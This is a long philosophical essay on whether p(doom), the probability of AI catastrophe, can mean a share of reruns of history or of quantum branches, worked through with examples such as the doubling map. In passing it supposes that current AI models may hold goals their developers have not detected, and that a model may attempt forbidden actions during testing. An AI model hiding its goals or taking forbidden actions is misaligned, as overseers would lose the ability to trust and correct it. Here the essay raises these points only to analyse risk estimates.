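# The probability of AI catastrophe as a share of reruns of history or of quantum branches

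## What is being claimed when p(doom) is called a share of reruns or branches?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by a stated date. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community focused on probability and reasoning. It became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI risk in 2023, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of giving such estimates. Published figures run from 0% to above 99%, and the mean among surveyed AI researchers is about 14%.

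Most people who give a p(doom) mean it as a degree of belief, but some explain it as a proportion. In one version, p(doom) is the fraction of runs that would end in catastrophe if history could be rerun many times from today. In the other, the universe constantly divides into branches, as in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and p(doom) is the share of branches in which catastrophe happens. We will call this proportion the "catastrophe share", without assuming that it exists.

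People mean different things by "doom". AISafety.info, a group of specialists and volunteers who write introductions to AI risk, collects the main variations in *What is "p(doom)"?*, drawing on a complaint by the writer Isaac King. Some people include dystopias that humans survive, while others count only extinction. Some count only disasters before a date such as 2040. Some leave out catastrophes in which humans misuse AI that works as intended. PauseAI, a campaign group, similarly warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that public estimates often omit the time horizon. This vagueness is a problem for any reading of p(doom), but it is worse for a share, because nobody can count the reruns that end in catastrophe before settling what counts as one and by when.

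### Credence, frequency, chance and determinism

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1, given their evidence. Someone who has seen a meeting's agenda and guest list might say there is a 50% chance that it will be a waste of time, without calculating the figure from a record of past meetings. AISafety.info gives the example of a sports viewer who thinks team A is 20% likely to win and so should be willing to bet against it at four to one, risking £4 to gain £1. By the viewer's own estimate that bet breaks even on average, since 0.8 × £1 − 0.2 × £4 = 0. The viewer can hold this credence even if the teams have never played each other, and a second viewer with different information can hold a different one without either being mistaken.

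An observed frequency is a count of what has happened. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe, because humanity has never gone extinct.

Objective chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. For example, a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life. Cosmos Institute treats chance and frequency both as what happens when you repeat something many times, but the distinction is useful for a history that has run only once. People learn about chances through repetition, but an event can have a chance without being repeated. If a laboratory only ever makes one atom of some isotope, the frequency of decay within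 the half-life will be either 0 or 1, even though the chance was 50%.

Determinism is the thesis that the exact state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, leaves only one possible future. For example, a computer card game that starts from the same seed (the number it uses to work out the shuffle) deals the same cards. A player who doesn't know the seed can reasonably have a credence of 1/52 that the ace of spades will come first, but if the program restarts a thousand times from that seed, the ace will come first either every time or never. So under determinism, a credence in an event can be between 0 and 1 even though the share of exact reruns in which the event happens must be either 0 or 1.

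A person's credence can differ from a share of repetitions even when real randomness is involved. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three faces you have seen, one has a star and two are blank, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star.

If someone rolls the die many thousands of times, the proportion of stars will settle near 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on whether the hidden faces have none, one, two or three stars. If each hidden face independently has a 1/3 probability of having a star, the probability-weighted average of these proportions is exactly 1/3. But the probability that the die's own long-run proportion is 1/3 is only 12/27, or about 44%, so someone who reasons well and says "one third" has probably named a figure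 that differs from the share.

Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, like not knowing what is on the die's hidden faces, and much less from randomness, like that of the roll. If that is right, a carefully considered p(doom) of 1/3 is compatible with the share of reruns or branches that end in catastrophe being near 0 or near 1.

### Two claims that sound alike

The rerun claim is that p(doom) is the fraction of reruns of history from now that end in AI catastrophe by the stated date. If 150 of 1,000 reruns ended that way, p(doom) would be about 15%. The claim doesn't depend on any view of quantum mechanics, but anyone making it has to explain where each rerun starts and why the reruns would turn out differently.

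The branch claim is that p(doom) is the share of future quantum branches in which AI catastrophe occurs. It presupposes the many-worlds interpretation, on which the quantum state divides into nearly independent histories called Everett branches. Quantum theory gives each branch a weight, and the share is the total weight of the branches with a catastrophe rather than the number of them. The different futures are all supposed to exist within a single run of the universe, so nothing is rerun.

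One can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone who thinks many-worlds is false can still imagine running history again. If many-worlds is true, the complete quantum state evolves deterministically, so restarting it exactly as it is would produce the same branches with the same weights each time. The share would then have to come from the branches within one run, since every run would be identical.

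Someone who says "In fifteen out of a hundred timelines we don't make it" could be defining p(doom) as a share. They could instead be guessing at a share that they take to be real but unknown. Or they could be using a vivid way of saying "15%", without making any claim about physics. Only the first two uses commit the speaker to the existence of a catastrophe share.

### Who uses the words literally

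The clearest definition is in *Making Sense of P(doom)*, a May 2025 essay on axionic.org, a philosophy site that takes many-worlds as literal fact. *Axio Archive Study* (2026), a catalogue of the site compiled by what it calls sub-agents, summarizes the essay's two definitions. Objective p(doom) is the measure of the quantum timelines in which doom occurs, which is real but inaccessible in practice. Subjective p(doom) is a best-informed estimate from the evidence, meant for use in decisions. "Measure" here is the squared amplitude of a branch, and the site's *Axionic Glossary* treats it as a physical quantity belonging to the future branches of a "vantage", the asker's here and now.

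The essay also requires a deadline, such as "within 100 years", because p(doom) as it defines it can rise with time. Let P(t) be the total weight of branches in which doom has occurred by time t. Every branch with doom by 2040 is also one with doom by 2050, so P(t) can never fall as t gets later, and since it cannot exceed 1, it must approach some limit. The summary adds that this limit is below 1, but that does not follow from the definition. With a steady risk of 1% per year, P(t) would reach about 63% after a century and continue towards 100%. If the risk were 5% in the first year and halved every year after that, P(t) would level off just under 10%. Calling p(doom) a "measure" does not settle which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on the future of AI.

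The summary also says that extending the timeframe does not increase the probability, because the branching structure is already in place at the start. This seems at first to contradict the points above, but it probably means that a later deadline picks out a larger set of branches without changing the branches themselves. On that reading, P(2050) can be higher than P(2040), but each is fixed for a given starting moment, whereas a credence can change whenever there is news.

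The essay defends the idea of a real but unknown share by analogy with cancer. A patient has some objective risk, and an estimate of it can guide sensible choices even though nobody knows the exact figure. The analogy shows that an inexact estimate can be useful, but it gives less support to the claim that p(doom) has an objective value. Doctors estimate a patient's risk from what happened to many similar patients, and there are no similar cases from which to estimate p(doom). Whether an objective figure lies behind the estimate is the point in dispute.

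A companion post, *Objective vs. Subjective Probability*, draws the same distinction between proportions of branches and an agent's credence, though the catalogue's entry for it is reconstructed from cross-references and so is weak evidence of the original wording. According to *Study Sequence 6*, the wider series links the two through regret: if your credences differ from the branch measures, you would accept some bet that most of your future selves, by weight, would wish you had refused. The series also allows credences about questions that involve no branching, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Some of the uncertainty behind p(doom) may be of this kind.

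AISafety.info, by contrast, defines p(doom) as subjective. A person who says 20% is expressing their own uncertainty, and the number may drift with whatever is on their mind. They are not claiming that doom has happened in 20% of some class of past cases, or that a formal model yields exactly that figure. The point about past cases rules out only an observed frequency, and defenders of the rerun claim never said that the reruns had taken place. But a number that can change with a person's mood while the evidence stays the same is not a share of branches.

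Cosmos Institute asserts that "every single P(doom) you hear is a subjective probability". The Axionic essay instead defines p(doom) as an objective probability. But it also describes that probability as inaccessible, so even a reader who fully accepts the definition can only state a subjective estimate. The two sources disagree about whether there is also an objective probability that would make the estimate right or wrong.

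Other uses of this vocabulary are looser:

- Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, treat branching as physically real and reason that, if they are bound to survive, it will be "either by unlikely luck or because p(DOOM) is small". They mean the branches literally, but the sentence does not define p(doom) as a share of them.
- *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* starts from a coin of unknown bias, where it makes sense to be 95% confident that the "true" probability of heads lies in some range, and then asks whether the same can hold for p(doom). Its character Harriet is undecided between several models of the world. These are rival accounts of the one world she lives in, so this is a way of organising credence.
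- Forecasters who average a risk over the different worlds we might live in usually mean the same as Harriet does. Their "worlds" are hypotheses.

A critic can also use reruns as the test of a real probability and argue that p(doom) fails it. On this view, an experimenter can repeat a radioactive decay experiment as often as she likes, but nobody has shown how quantum randomness would make repeated histories of AI turn out noticeably differently, so p(doom) must reflect missing information.

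### What the public hears

The term p(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines p(doom) as shorthand for a "best guess" and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The estimates it lists include 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at 10% to 20% and says that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

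That explanation treats p(doom) as a credence and involves no reruns or branches. But listeners may well take such a figure as an estimate of how likely the event really is, as Cosmos Institute suggests the average viewer did when an investment strategist told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. Reading the figure as a share gives those listeners something definite to have in mind. If the estimates are shares, Yampolskiy's means that one rerun in 10,000 escapes catastrophe, and Amodei's means that at least three in four do. They cannot both be right if they use the same definition of doom, deadline and starting point. As credences, both could be coherent responses to different evidence and assumptions.

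It would be hard to find out whose estimate of the catastrophe share was right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the site normaltech.ai, argues that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only through inductive, deductive or subjective estimation. Induction would need a record of comparable cases, and deduction would need a trustworthy model of how AI and the world's response to it will develop. Without either, an estimate of the share comes from the same judgement as a credence, even if the share itself is a physical quantity.

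Much depends on whether the catastrophe share is well defined, meaning that reruns or branches would contain one definite proportion of catastrophes even if nobody could discover it. A second question is what a rerun holds fixed. It might be the position of every particle, or only the facts that a well-informed newspaper could print this morning, and the share could differ between the two. If both questions have answers, a third is whether the share differs from a credence in any way that should change what a person believes or does.

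## What is held fixed when history is rerun?

Repeating an experiment requires deciding what counts as the same experiment. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) treats this decision as a protocol that specifies the actions to take, the kind of system to act on, and the surroundings. The probabilities emerge from the frequencies when the protocol is followed repeatedly. A protocol for tossing coins must leave out the exact speed and spin of each toss, because a coin launched in exactly the same way through exactly the same air would land the same way every time, quantum effects aside.

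Nobody has written a protocol for rerunning history. It would have to specify which moment to start from, how closely to copy the conditions at that moment, and whether people's decisions may vary. Different choices can give different shares of reruns that end in catastrophe, and some give no definite share.

### Copying the exact state

The strictest protocol starts every rerun with each particle in the same position and moving the same way. If the laws of nature are deterministic, every rerun then has the same outcome, so the catastrophe share is 0 or 1, as with the card game that restarts from the same seed.

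If the laws are indeterministic, exact reruns can have different outcomes. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) describes a universe with one particle on a line, which moves one place left or right in each period, with a chance of ½ each way. After four periods it has followed one of 16 equally likely paths. Five of those paths end at least two places to the right of the start, so if we call that a catastrophe, its chance is 5/16, or about 31%. On this protocol, the catastrophe share is the chance that the laws give. Quantum mechanics may supply such chances, but whether they make much difference to AI is a separate question.

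We cannot tell by observation whether the world is deterministic. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016) repeats an argument for this by the physicist van Kampen. In his argument, one world is indeterministic, and every event in a second world copies what happened in the first a million years earlier. The second world follows a deterministic rule, yet its inhabitants have exactly the same experiences as the people they copy. So if p(doom) is defined as the share of exact reruns that end in catastrophe, we cannot learn from experience whether it could be anything other than 0% or 100%.

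Exact copies are also unlike anything people have experienced. Caprara and Vulpiani quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who said in 1873 that "nothing ever happens twice". Maxwell thought that science in practice uses the looser principle that similar causes have similar effects, and he knew that even this principle fails for unstable systems.

### Copying a rough description

People who talk about rerunning the present usually mean keeping only the same people, institutions, AI models and public knowledge. An enormous number of exact physical states fit that description. Some differ only in the motion of air molecules in a server room, while others differ in ways that matter, such as what an AI company has discovered but not yet published.

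Under deterministic laws, each of these exact states either leads to catastrophe or doesn't. The catastrophe share is the size of the set of states that lead to catastrophe, divided by the size of the whole set. But states that vary continuously aren't countable in any obvious way, so "size" needs a measure, which the rough description doesn't specify.

In some systems the choice of measure hardly matters. *Less is Different* (2011) explains this with an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, a roulette wheel divided into alternating red and black arcs. Under certain assumptions, the probability of stopping on red approaches ½ as the number of arcs grows, however the wheel spins and slows. When the arcs are narrow, a tiny change in the initial speed changes the result from red to black, so any reasonably smooth distribution of speeds makes the two colors about equally likely.

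Philosophers call this the method of arbitrary functions. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) says that the physics "swamps" the starting distribution, so that a wide range of starting distributions converge on the same final one. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold calls the resulting probabilities "epistemic chances". He regards them as a hybrid of credence and chance because the starting distribution can simply be somebody's beliefs, while the dynamics largely determine the final distribution.

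### A worked example

A simple system called the doubling map shows when this swamping works. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1, drops anything before the decimal point, and repeats. Caprara and Vulpiani use it as an example of chaos in a deterministic system. If x is written in binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left. A difference in the twentieth digit is less than one part in 500,000 at the start, but after 19 steps it is in the first digit.

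Suppose history stops after n steps, and "catastrophe" means x is below 0.3 at that point. From an exact start, every rerun gives the same result. Starting at 1/7, for example, x cycles through 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. If history stops after 10 steps, x is 2/7, or about 0.286, so every rerun ends in catastrophe. If it stops after 20 steps, x is 4/7, so no rerun ends in catastrophe.

Now suppose the starting description gives only the first 10 binary digits of x. A rerun can then begin anywhere in the interval of width 1/1,024 that those digits define.

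After 5 steps, five of the known digits remain, which locates x to within 1/32. Of the 32 possible patterns for those digits, nine guarantee catastrophe and 22 rule it out. The result depends on the unknown digits only for the pattern 01001, which covers the values from 0.28125 to 0.3125. So the known digits nearly always determine the result, and the measure is then irrelevant.

After 10 steps, the known digits are all gone and the cell has stretched to cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The share of reruns that end in catastrophe, which means below 0.3, differs between measures that fit the same ten digits. If the measure spreads its weight uniformly within the cell, the share is 30%. If the weight rises in a straight line from zero at the bottom of the cell, the share is 0.3², or 9%. If it falls in a straight line to zero at the top, the share is 51%.

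With more steps, the stretched cell wraps around the range N times, where N is 2 to the power n − 10. This divides the original cell into N equal slices, and the starting points that lead to catastrophe are those in the first three-tenths of each slice. If the slices are numbered from 0, the rising measure gives the catastrophic part of slice j a weight of (0.6j + 0.09)/N². These weights add up to a total share of 0.3 − 0.21/N, compared with 0.3 + 0.21/N for the falling measure.

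| Steps | Uniform measure | Rising measure | Falling measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 11 | 30% | 19.5% | 40.5% |
| 12 | 30% | 24.8% | 35.3% |
| 15 | 30% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| 20 | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Caprara and Vulpiani ran two similar tests on a computer. They scattered 100,000 starting points between 0.1 and 0.2 in the first test, and between 0.4 and 0.55 in the second. After about 12 steps, the points in both tests had spread almost evenly from 0 to 1.

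The choice of measure therefore matters most in the first few chaotic steps after the known facts stop determining the outcome. A more detailed description only delays this period. With 20 known digits instead of 10, the same disagreement between measures would appear at step 20.

Different measures can still give different catastrophe shares after many steps. For example, a measure that counts only starting points whose 21st and 22nd digits are both 0 gives a share of 100% after 20 steps, because those digits then come first and x is below 0.25. This measure looks contrived, but the doubling map alone does not rule it out.

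de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, distinguishes three senses in which a probability might be objective and argues that the method cannot show that a system's dynamics make its probabilities objective in any of them. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) raises a related difficulty. Whoever uses the method has to justify the starting distribution, and has to do it without appealing to probabilities, since otherwise the method explains probabilities by means of other probabilities.

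The philosopher Barry Loewer has proposed a way to single out one measure. He adopts David Lewis's view that the laws of nature are the statements that best combine simplicity with information about the world. According to *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020), Loewer suggests that a uniform measure over the universe's possible initial states could be one of those statements, because it is simple and very informative. If so, a rough description of today would have a definite catastrophe share, even if nobody could calculate it. But how to understand such probabilities is still an open problem for those who think that laws govern events rather than summarise them.

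### Which case does AI history resemble?

After 20 steps of the doubling map, the share is about 30% under any of the three measures in the table, whatever the ten known digits were. If AI history were like that, nothing in today's news would bear on whether catastrophe happens. People who revise their p(doom) after a new model or law clearly think otherwise.

Each spin of a roulette wheel is chaotic, but the proportion of red on the wheel stays the same. History too seems to have details that small disturbances quickly scramble, such as who meets whom at a conference, and facts that last, such as how many advanced chip factories exist. If a rough description of the starting state leaves out only the first kind, the choice of probability measure over the exact states that fit it may not matter much after a few years.

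Leaving a lasting fact out of the description is more serious. Suppose that the threshold for catastrophe in the doubling map is 0.1 for some starting states and 0.5 for the others, and that the description doesn't specify which threshold applies. After many steps, a measure that gives both groups equal weight produces a share of 30%, while one that gives nine-tenths of the weight to the group with the lower threshold produces 14%. Further steps don't remove this difference.

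Something similar may be true of AI. Today's most capable models may already have goals that their developers have not detected. Whether they do is a lasting fact that the public doesn't know, and exact states with either answer may fit everything the public does know. The share then depends on how much weight the measure gives to each group of states, and no amount of chaos in human affairs will remove that dependence. So AI history probably resembles the 20-step case in its small accidents and the 10-step case in its hidden facts, and the hidden facts could easily matter more.

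### Can a rough description have chances of its own?

List and Pivato argue that an event can have an objective chance between 0 and 1 at the level of a rough description, even if the underlying physics is deterministic. This is one way to defend the share without referring to exact states.

Their argument starts with the effect of leaving detail out of a description. In one of their examples, five histories follow separate, fully determined paths through the real numbers. If every value is rounded to the nearest whole number, the five histories are indistinguishable until time 9, after which they diverge. The same past then has several possible futures, so history is indeterministic at the level of whole numbers.

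They then show how chances could arise there, with a close relative of the doubling map. They record only whether x is in the lower half of the range (A) or the upper half (B). Every sequence of As and Bs is possible. Sequences of the same length correspond to starting intervals of equal width, which suggests giving them equal chances, as with tosses of a fair coin. These chances meet the conditions philosophers commonly place on objective chance. For example, only events that are still possible have a chance above zero, and anyone who learns the chance of an event should adopt it as their credence.

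At the level of As and Bs, the most anyone can know about the past is the sequence of letters so far, which leaves the next letter open. A critic will object that the exact state settles the next letter, so its real chance is 0 or 1. List and Pivato call this objection a category mistake, because it combines an event from the rough description with information from the exact one.

They apply the same test to human affairs. Police who forecast next month's thefts in a neighbourhood are dealing with chance, because even a complete record of the city's social history would not determine the number. Detectives who think it one-third likely that Jones committed a particular murder are expressing only a credence, since the complete record would show whether he did. By this test, AI catastrophe might have a 15% chance at the level of people and institutions, even if the state of the world's particles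 already determines the outcome.

One objection is that such chances change with the description. For example, if the doubling map starts at 1/7 and the description includes only the first digit, with all later digits equally likely, the chance of catastrophe after 5 steps is 30%. If the description includes ten digits, the chance is zero. List and Pivato accept this. They define a chance relative to a level of description and make no claim that any level is objectively correct. On their view, "the chance of AI catastrophe" is incomplete until the speaker names a level, though a defender of the rerun claim could do that.

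Finding the number is harder. List and Pivato acknowledge in a footnote that many other assignments of chances would satisfy their conditions. They favour the even one because it treats A and B alike, and they need only one example to show that such chances are possible. The history of AI companies and governments has no comparable symmetry, and nobody knows of laws at that level that would yield a chance. Their argument is therefore compatible with there being a chance of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't show that there is one.

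Critics can also reject the rule against mixing levels. Each rough history is a collection of exact histories, so it seems meaningful to ask how likely a rough history is given the exact state, even if the answer is always 0 or 1. List and Pivato respond that such a critic can no longer distinguish the chance that the next throw of two dice will come up double ones from a credence that the last throw, still hidden behind a barrier, came up that way. The distinction is useful, but the critic can draw it without calling either figure a chance, by asking which uncertainty would remain for someone who knew everything about the past at the human scale.

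### The reference class problem

The share of reruns that end in catastrophe depends on how the starting point is described, which is an instance of the reference class problem. A 60-year-old woman who smokes and swims every day belongs to the classes of 60-year-old women, smokers and daily swimmers. The proportion of people who live to 80 may differ between these classes, so it is unclear which proportion is her probability of living to 80. In the rerun claim, the class is made up of exact states of the world, and the starting description determines which states belong to it.

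Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations also face it, including some that define probability as degree of belief. He thinks the remaining versions escape it by constraining probabilities so little that it is unclear why anyone should be guided by them.

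Hájek's partial remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, the woman has no single probability of living to 80. She has one given that she smokes, another given that she swims, and another given both. Likewise, the catastrophe share would have one value given a particular description and a different value given a fuller one. This removes the apparent contradiction between the figures, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which one to act on.

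*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that switching from shares to credences does not avoid the difficulty, because someone forming a credence about a single case still needs to know which objective facts should constrain it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual, even with a lot of data. AI catastrophe by 2050 is a single case, so these tools would not solve the problem there.

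### Where the reruns begin

Even a complete description describes a particular moment, the branch point, after which the reruns may differ. Suppose that reruns starting just before an election produce government A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that the share ending in catastrophe is 10% under A and 25% under B. The share from before the election is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 25%, or 16%. The morning after the election, it is either 10% or 25%, depending on which government won. Neither result means the 16% was wrong, because the figures cover different sets of reruns. In List and Pivato's framework, the later chance can be the earlier chance conditional on what has happened in between.

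Moving the branch point back by decades changes what the share measures even more. If the reruns begin before researchers adopted deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI, then in some of them the field might pursue other methods for another 50 years and build nothing dangerous by 2050. The share of these reruns that end in catastrophe by 2050 could be much lower than the share of reruns that begin today, even if our own situation is dire.

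An early start has the advantage of giving small differences more time to grow, so the share may depend less on the choice of measure, as in the lower rows of the table. But many of those reruns would lack today's AI companies and models, which people want to know about when they ask for a p(doom).

### Whether our own choices vary

Whether people's decisions, including those of the person asking, can vary between reruns also depends on what is held fixed. If the laws are deterministic and the reruns copy the exact state, everyone decides the same thing every time. If the reruns match only a rough description of that state, decisions can vary along with everything else.

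Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of variation amounts to a real ability to choose. In the essay *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List extends the argument about levels to human action, arguing that several choices can be open to a person at the level of psychology even if physics allows only one. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) builds a probabilistic model from List's assumptions and concludes that physical determinism rules out choosing otherwise.

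The catastrophe share does not depend on who is right. As long as some exact states that fit the description lead a government to pause AI development and others do not, the reruns include both outcomes, and each has a share under a given measure.

Comparing reruns in which governments pause AI development with reruns in which they don't can mislead us about whether a pause helps. Suppose that in 1,000 reruns, governments find alarming evidence about AI in 200 and pause only in those. Catastrophe follows in 60 of the 200, but would have followed in 100 without the pause. It also follows in 80 of the other 800, so the overall share is 14%. The share is 30% where governments paused and 10% where they did not, which makes the pause look harmful even though it prevented 40 catastrophes. Measuring its effect would require running the 200 alarming histories again with everything the same except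 the pause, so the protocol would have to set whether governments pause instead of leaving them free to decide.

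## Would imagined reruns have a definite share of catastrophes?

Even if everyone agrees on a starting description, the catastrophe share, meaning the fraction of reruns from that start that end in catastrophe, depends on which reruns you happen to get. If each rerun independently has a 15% chance of catastrophe, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain between 128 and 172 catastrophes. The probability of exactly 150 is about 3.5%, and the next batch of 1,000 would probably give a different figure.

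Finite frequentism holds that a probability is the fraction of actual trials with a given result. Because history runs only once, this view makes the probability of AI catastrophe either 0 or 1. Getting a share such as 15% requires imagined reruns, and enough of them that chance variation has a negligible effect on the share.

### An endless series

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, hypothetical frequentism defines the probability of a result as the limit that its relative frequency would have in an infinite series of trials. On this view, a p(doom) of 15% means that if history were rerun from today without end, the share of catastrophes among the reruns so far would have a limit of 15%. This means that for any margin around 15%, however narrow, the share would eventually stay within that margin.

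Hájek's *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009) argues against this definition, and Hájek has made another fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, describes the two sets as a supposed dilemma. Finite frequencies are ratios of whole numbers, so they can't equal the irrational probabilities, such as 1/√2, that physics sometimes needs. The limit of the frequencies in an endless series can be irrational, but nobody ever observes an endless series. Irrational numbers hardly matter for p(doom), which people round to the nearest 5% at best, but several of the objections to endless series matter much more.

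There may be no fact about what an endless series of reruns would contain. If each rerun really is a matter of chance, nothing settles how the next one would end, let alone all of them. Running the series also raises physical problems. Even tossing a coin forever would require a coin that never wears out, which may mean breaking the laws of nature, and rerunning history would require the whole world to return to today's state again and again. A defender can say that this is only a thought experiment and needn't be physically possible, but that doesn't settle how the reruns would end.

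If the result of each rerun is open, the limit that the share of catastrophes approaches is open too. A fair coin could land heads forever, and a series of reruns that each had a 15% chance of catastrophe could consist entirely of catastrophes. That series has a probability of zero, but this doesn't rule it out, because every other particular endless series also has a probability of zero, including whichever one occurs. The defender can say only that the share would settle at 15% *with probability 1*, which makes the definition circular because it uses probability to define probability.

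The same circle appears in the law of large numbers, the theorem that makes counting reruns sound like a good way to define p(doom). It covers independent trials that all have the same probability p of some result. In n trials, the probability that the observed share differs from p by at least ε is no more than

p(1 − p) / (nε²),

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is 15% and ε is one percentage point, the bound is 1,275/n. So after 127,500 reruns, there is at most a 1% probability that the share lies outside the range from 14% to 16%.

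The theorem is reassuring to anyone who already has a p, but it cannot explain what p is, because it already relies on probability. It starts from a probability for each trial, it assumes that the trials are independent (which is also a probabilistic idea), and its conclusion holds "with probability 1". Reading that phrase as a frequency too would require an endless series of endless series, and the claim that almost all of those settle at 15% would need the same explanation again.

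The circularity is easiest to see if the laws are deterministic and the starting description is rough, so that the share of catastrophes depends on a measure over exact starting states. If those states are picked at random according to that measure, the share will almost certainly approach the figure the measure gives as the reruns continue. Endless reruns would therefore only reproduce a figure that was fixed when somebody chose the measure.

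A finite number of reruns would not determine the limiting share of catastrophes. If each rerun had a 15% chance of catastrophe, the probability that ten reruns all escaped it would be about 20%, and the probability that all ten ended in it would be about six in a billion. Even a million reruns would be only the start of an infinite series, and any start is compatible with any limit. Scientists routinely estimate probabilities from limited samples, but they do so by assuming that the trials share a stable probability, which is what the frequentist was trying to define.

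The share of one kind of item in an endless series can also depend on the order in which the items are listed. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If three odd numbers come before each even one (1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, ...), every number still appears exactly once, but the share approaches 1/4. Likewise, if an endless series of reruns contains infinitely many catastrophes and infinitely many escapes, listing three escapes for each catastrophe gives a catastrophe share of 25%, and listing nineteen gives 5%.

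For coin tosses, the obvious order to prefer is the order in which they happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reason to doubt that even this order is always privileged, since tosses on a train moving back and forth have one order in time and another from west to east. Imagined reruns don't have even an order in time, because they all start on the same date and none happens before or after another.

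A defender can number the reruns in advance, without looking at how they end. That would rule out the reordering trick, since you cannot put three escapes before each catastrophe without knowing which reruns are which. The mathematician Richard von Mises built a similar restriction into his theory of probability. He required the limit to stay the same in any endless subseries selected by a rule that uses only the earlier results.

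But von Mises held that probability applies only to endless series, and that it is meaningless to speak of one person's probability of dying. By his standard, the one history we live in would have no probability of catastrophe, even if the endless reruns did, which few people who state a p(doom) would like.

Steeger quotes Hájek's verdict that finite frequentism is "good methodology, bad analysis", meaning that counting is a good way to estimate a probability but a bad account of what a probability is. A similar distinction could rescue the talk of reruns. Steeger treats hypothetical frequencies as approximations, and a person who says "about 150 in 1,000 reruns" could likewise mean that the chance of catastrophe is 15% and that a large batch of reruns would probably come out near that. The objections above don't apply to this use, but something other than the reruns then has to determine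 the chance.

### Propensities

One candidate is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up. The frequency is then evidence or an illustration of the probability, and need not be the probability itself. Philosophers often credit this view to Karl Popper, who published it in 1957, but the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had the main idea by 1910. Peirce wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property rather like a person's habit. The die has this property even while it sits in the box, and people can learn about it by rolling the die.

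For AI, the claim would be that today's world has a tendency of strength 0.15 to produce a catastrophe by the stated date. This tendency would exist without any reruns, so the view avoids the problem with reordering and doesn't depend on there being any fact about an endless series. It also suits an event that can happen only once.

It is hard to say what "a tendency of strength 0.15" means. One of Popper's answers is that it is a disposition to produce the result in about 15% of cases if the experiment is repeated very often. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, objects that this assumes a non-probabilistic link between probabilities and frequencies, and that no such link exists. A fair die can land on six a thousand times in a row, though this is very unlikely. Popper's answer is therefore circular in the same way as an appeal to the law of large numbers.

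Alternatively, the propensity could be a tendency to produce the result on this one occasion, with no mention of long runs. That avoids Rosenthal's objection, but "strength 0.15" then means very little unless we have some other way to measure it. We do for a die, because its faces are nearly alike, physicists can describe how it tumbles, and anyone can roll it again. For a radioactive atom, we can calculate the figure from quantum theory and check it against plenty of other atoms of the same kind.

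For "AI catastrophe from now", the set-up is the entire world, including its companies, armies, data centres and elections, and there is no second copy to test. Propensities also belong to a *type* of situation, so the speaker still has to choose how to describe the starting situation. Different descriptions may give different propensities, just as they may give different shares of reruns.

Narrower events in AI development are better candidates for having a definite tendency to occur. A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of options, so a particular model in a particular test may well have a definite tendency to attempt a forbidden action. Researchers can estimate that tendency by running the test 10,000 times and counting the attempts. A catastrophe would depend on many such events, along with wars, laws and business decisions, and nobody knows a rule for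 combining them into one tendency.

### Reruns that people have carried out

Climate scientists rerun history in computer simulations. In *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015) ran the same climate model thirty times over the years 1920 to 2100. The starting states of 28 runs differed from that of the first only by random shifts in air temperature of about 10⁻¹⁴ K, a hundred-trillionth of a degree. (One other run started with slightly different ocean temperatures.) Within weeks, the simulated atmosphere showed no trace of its starting state, and each run had its own weather from then on.

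By 2100 the world had warmed by about 5 K in every run, with a spread of only 0.4 K. Regional trends varied far more. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the east coast of the United States warmed by about 3 K in one run and cooled by about 3 K in another. Between 2013 and 2046, winters in part of Asia warmed by 6 K in one run and cooled by 3 K in another. So a tiny change at the start could reverse a region's trend over three decades while barely changing the global trend over nearly two centuries.

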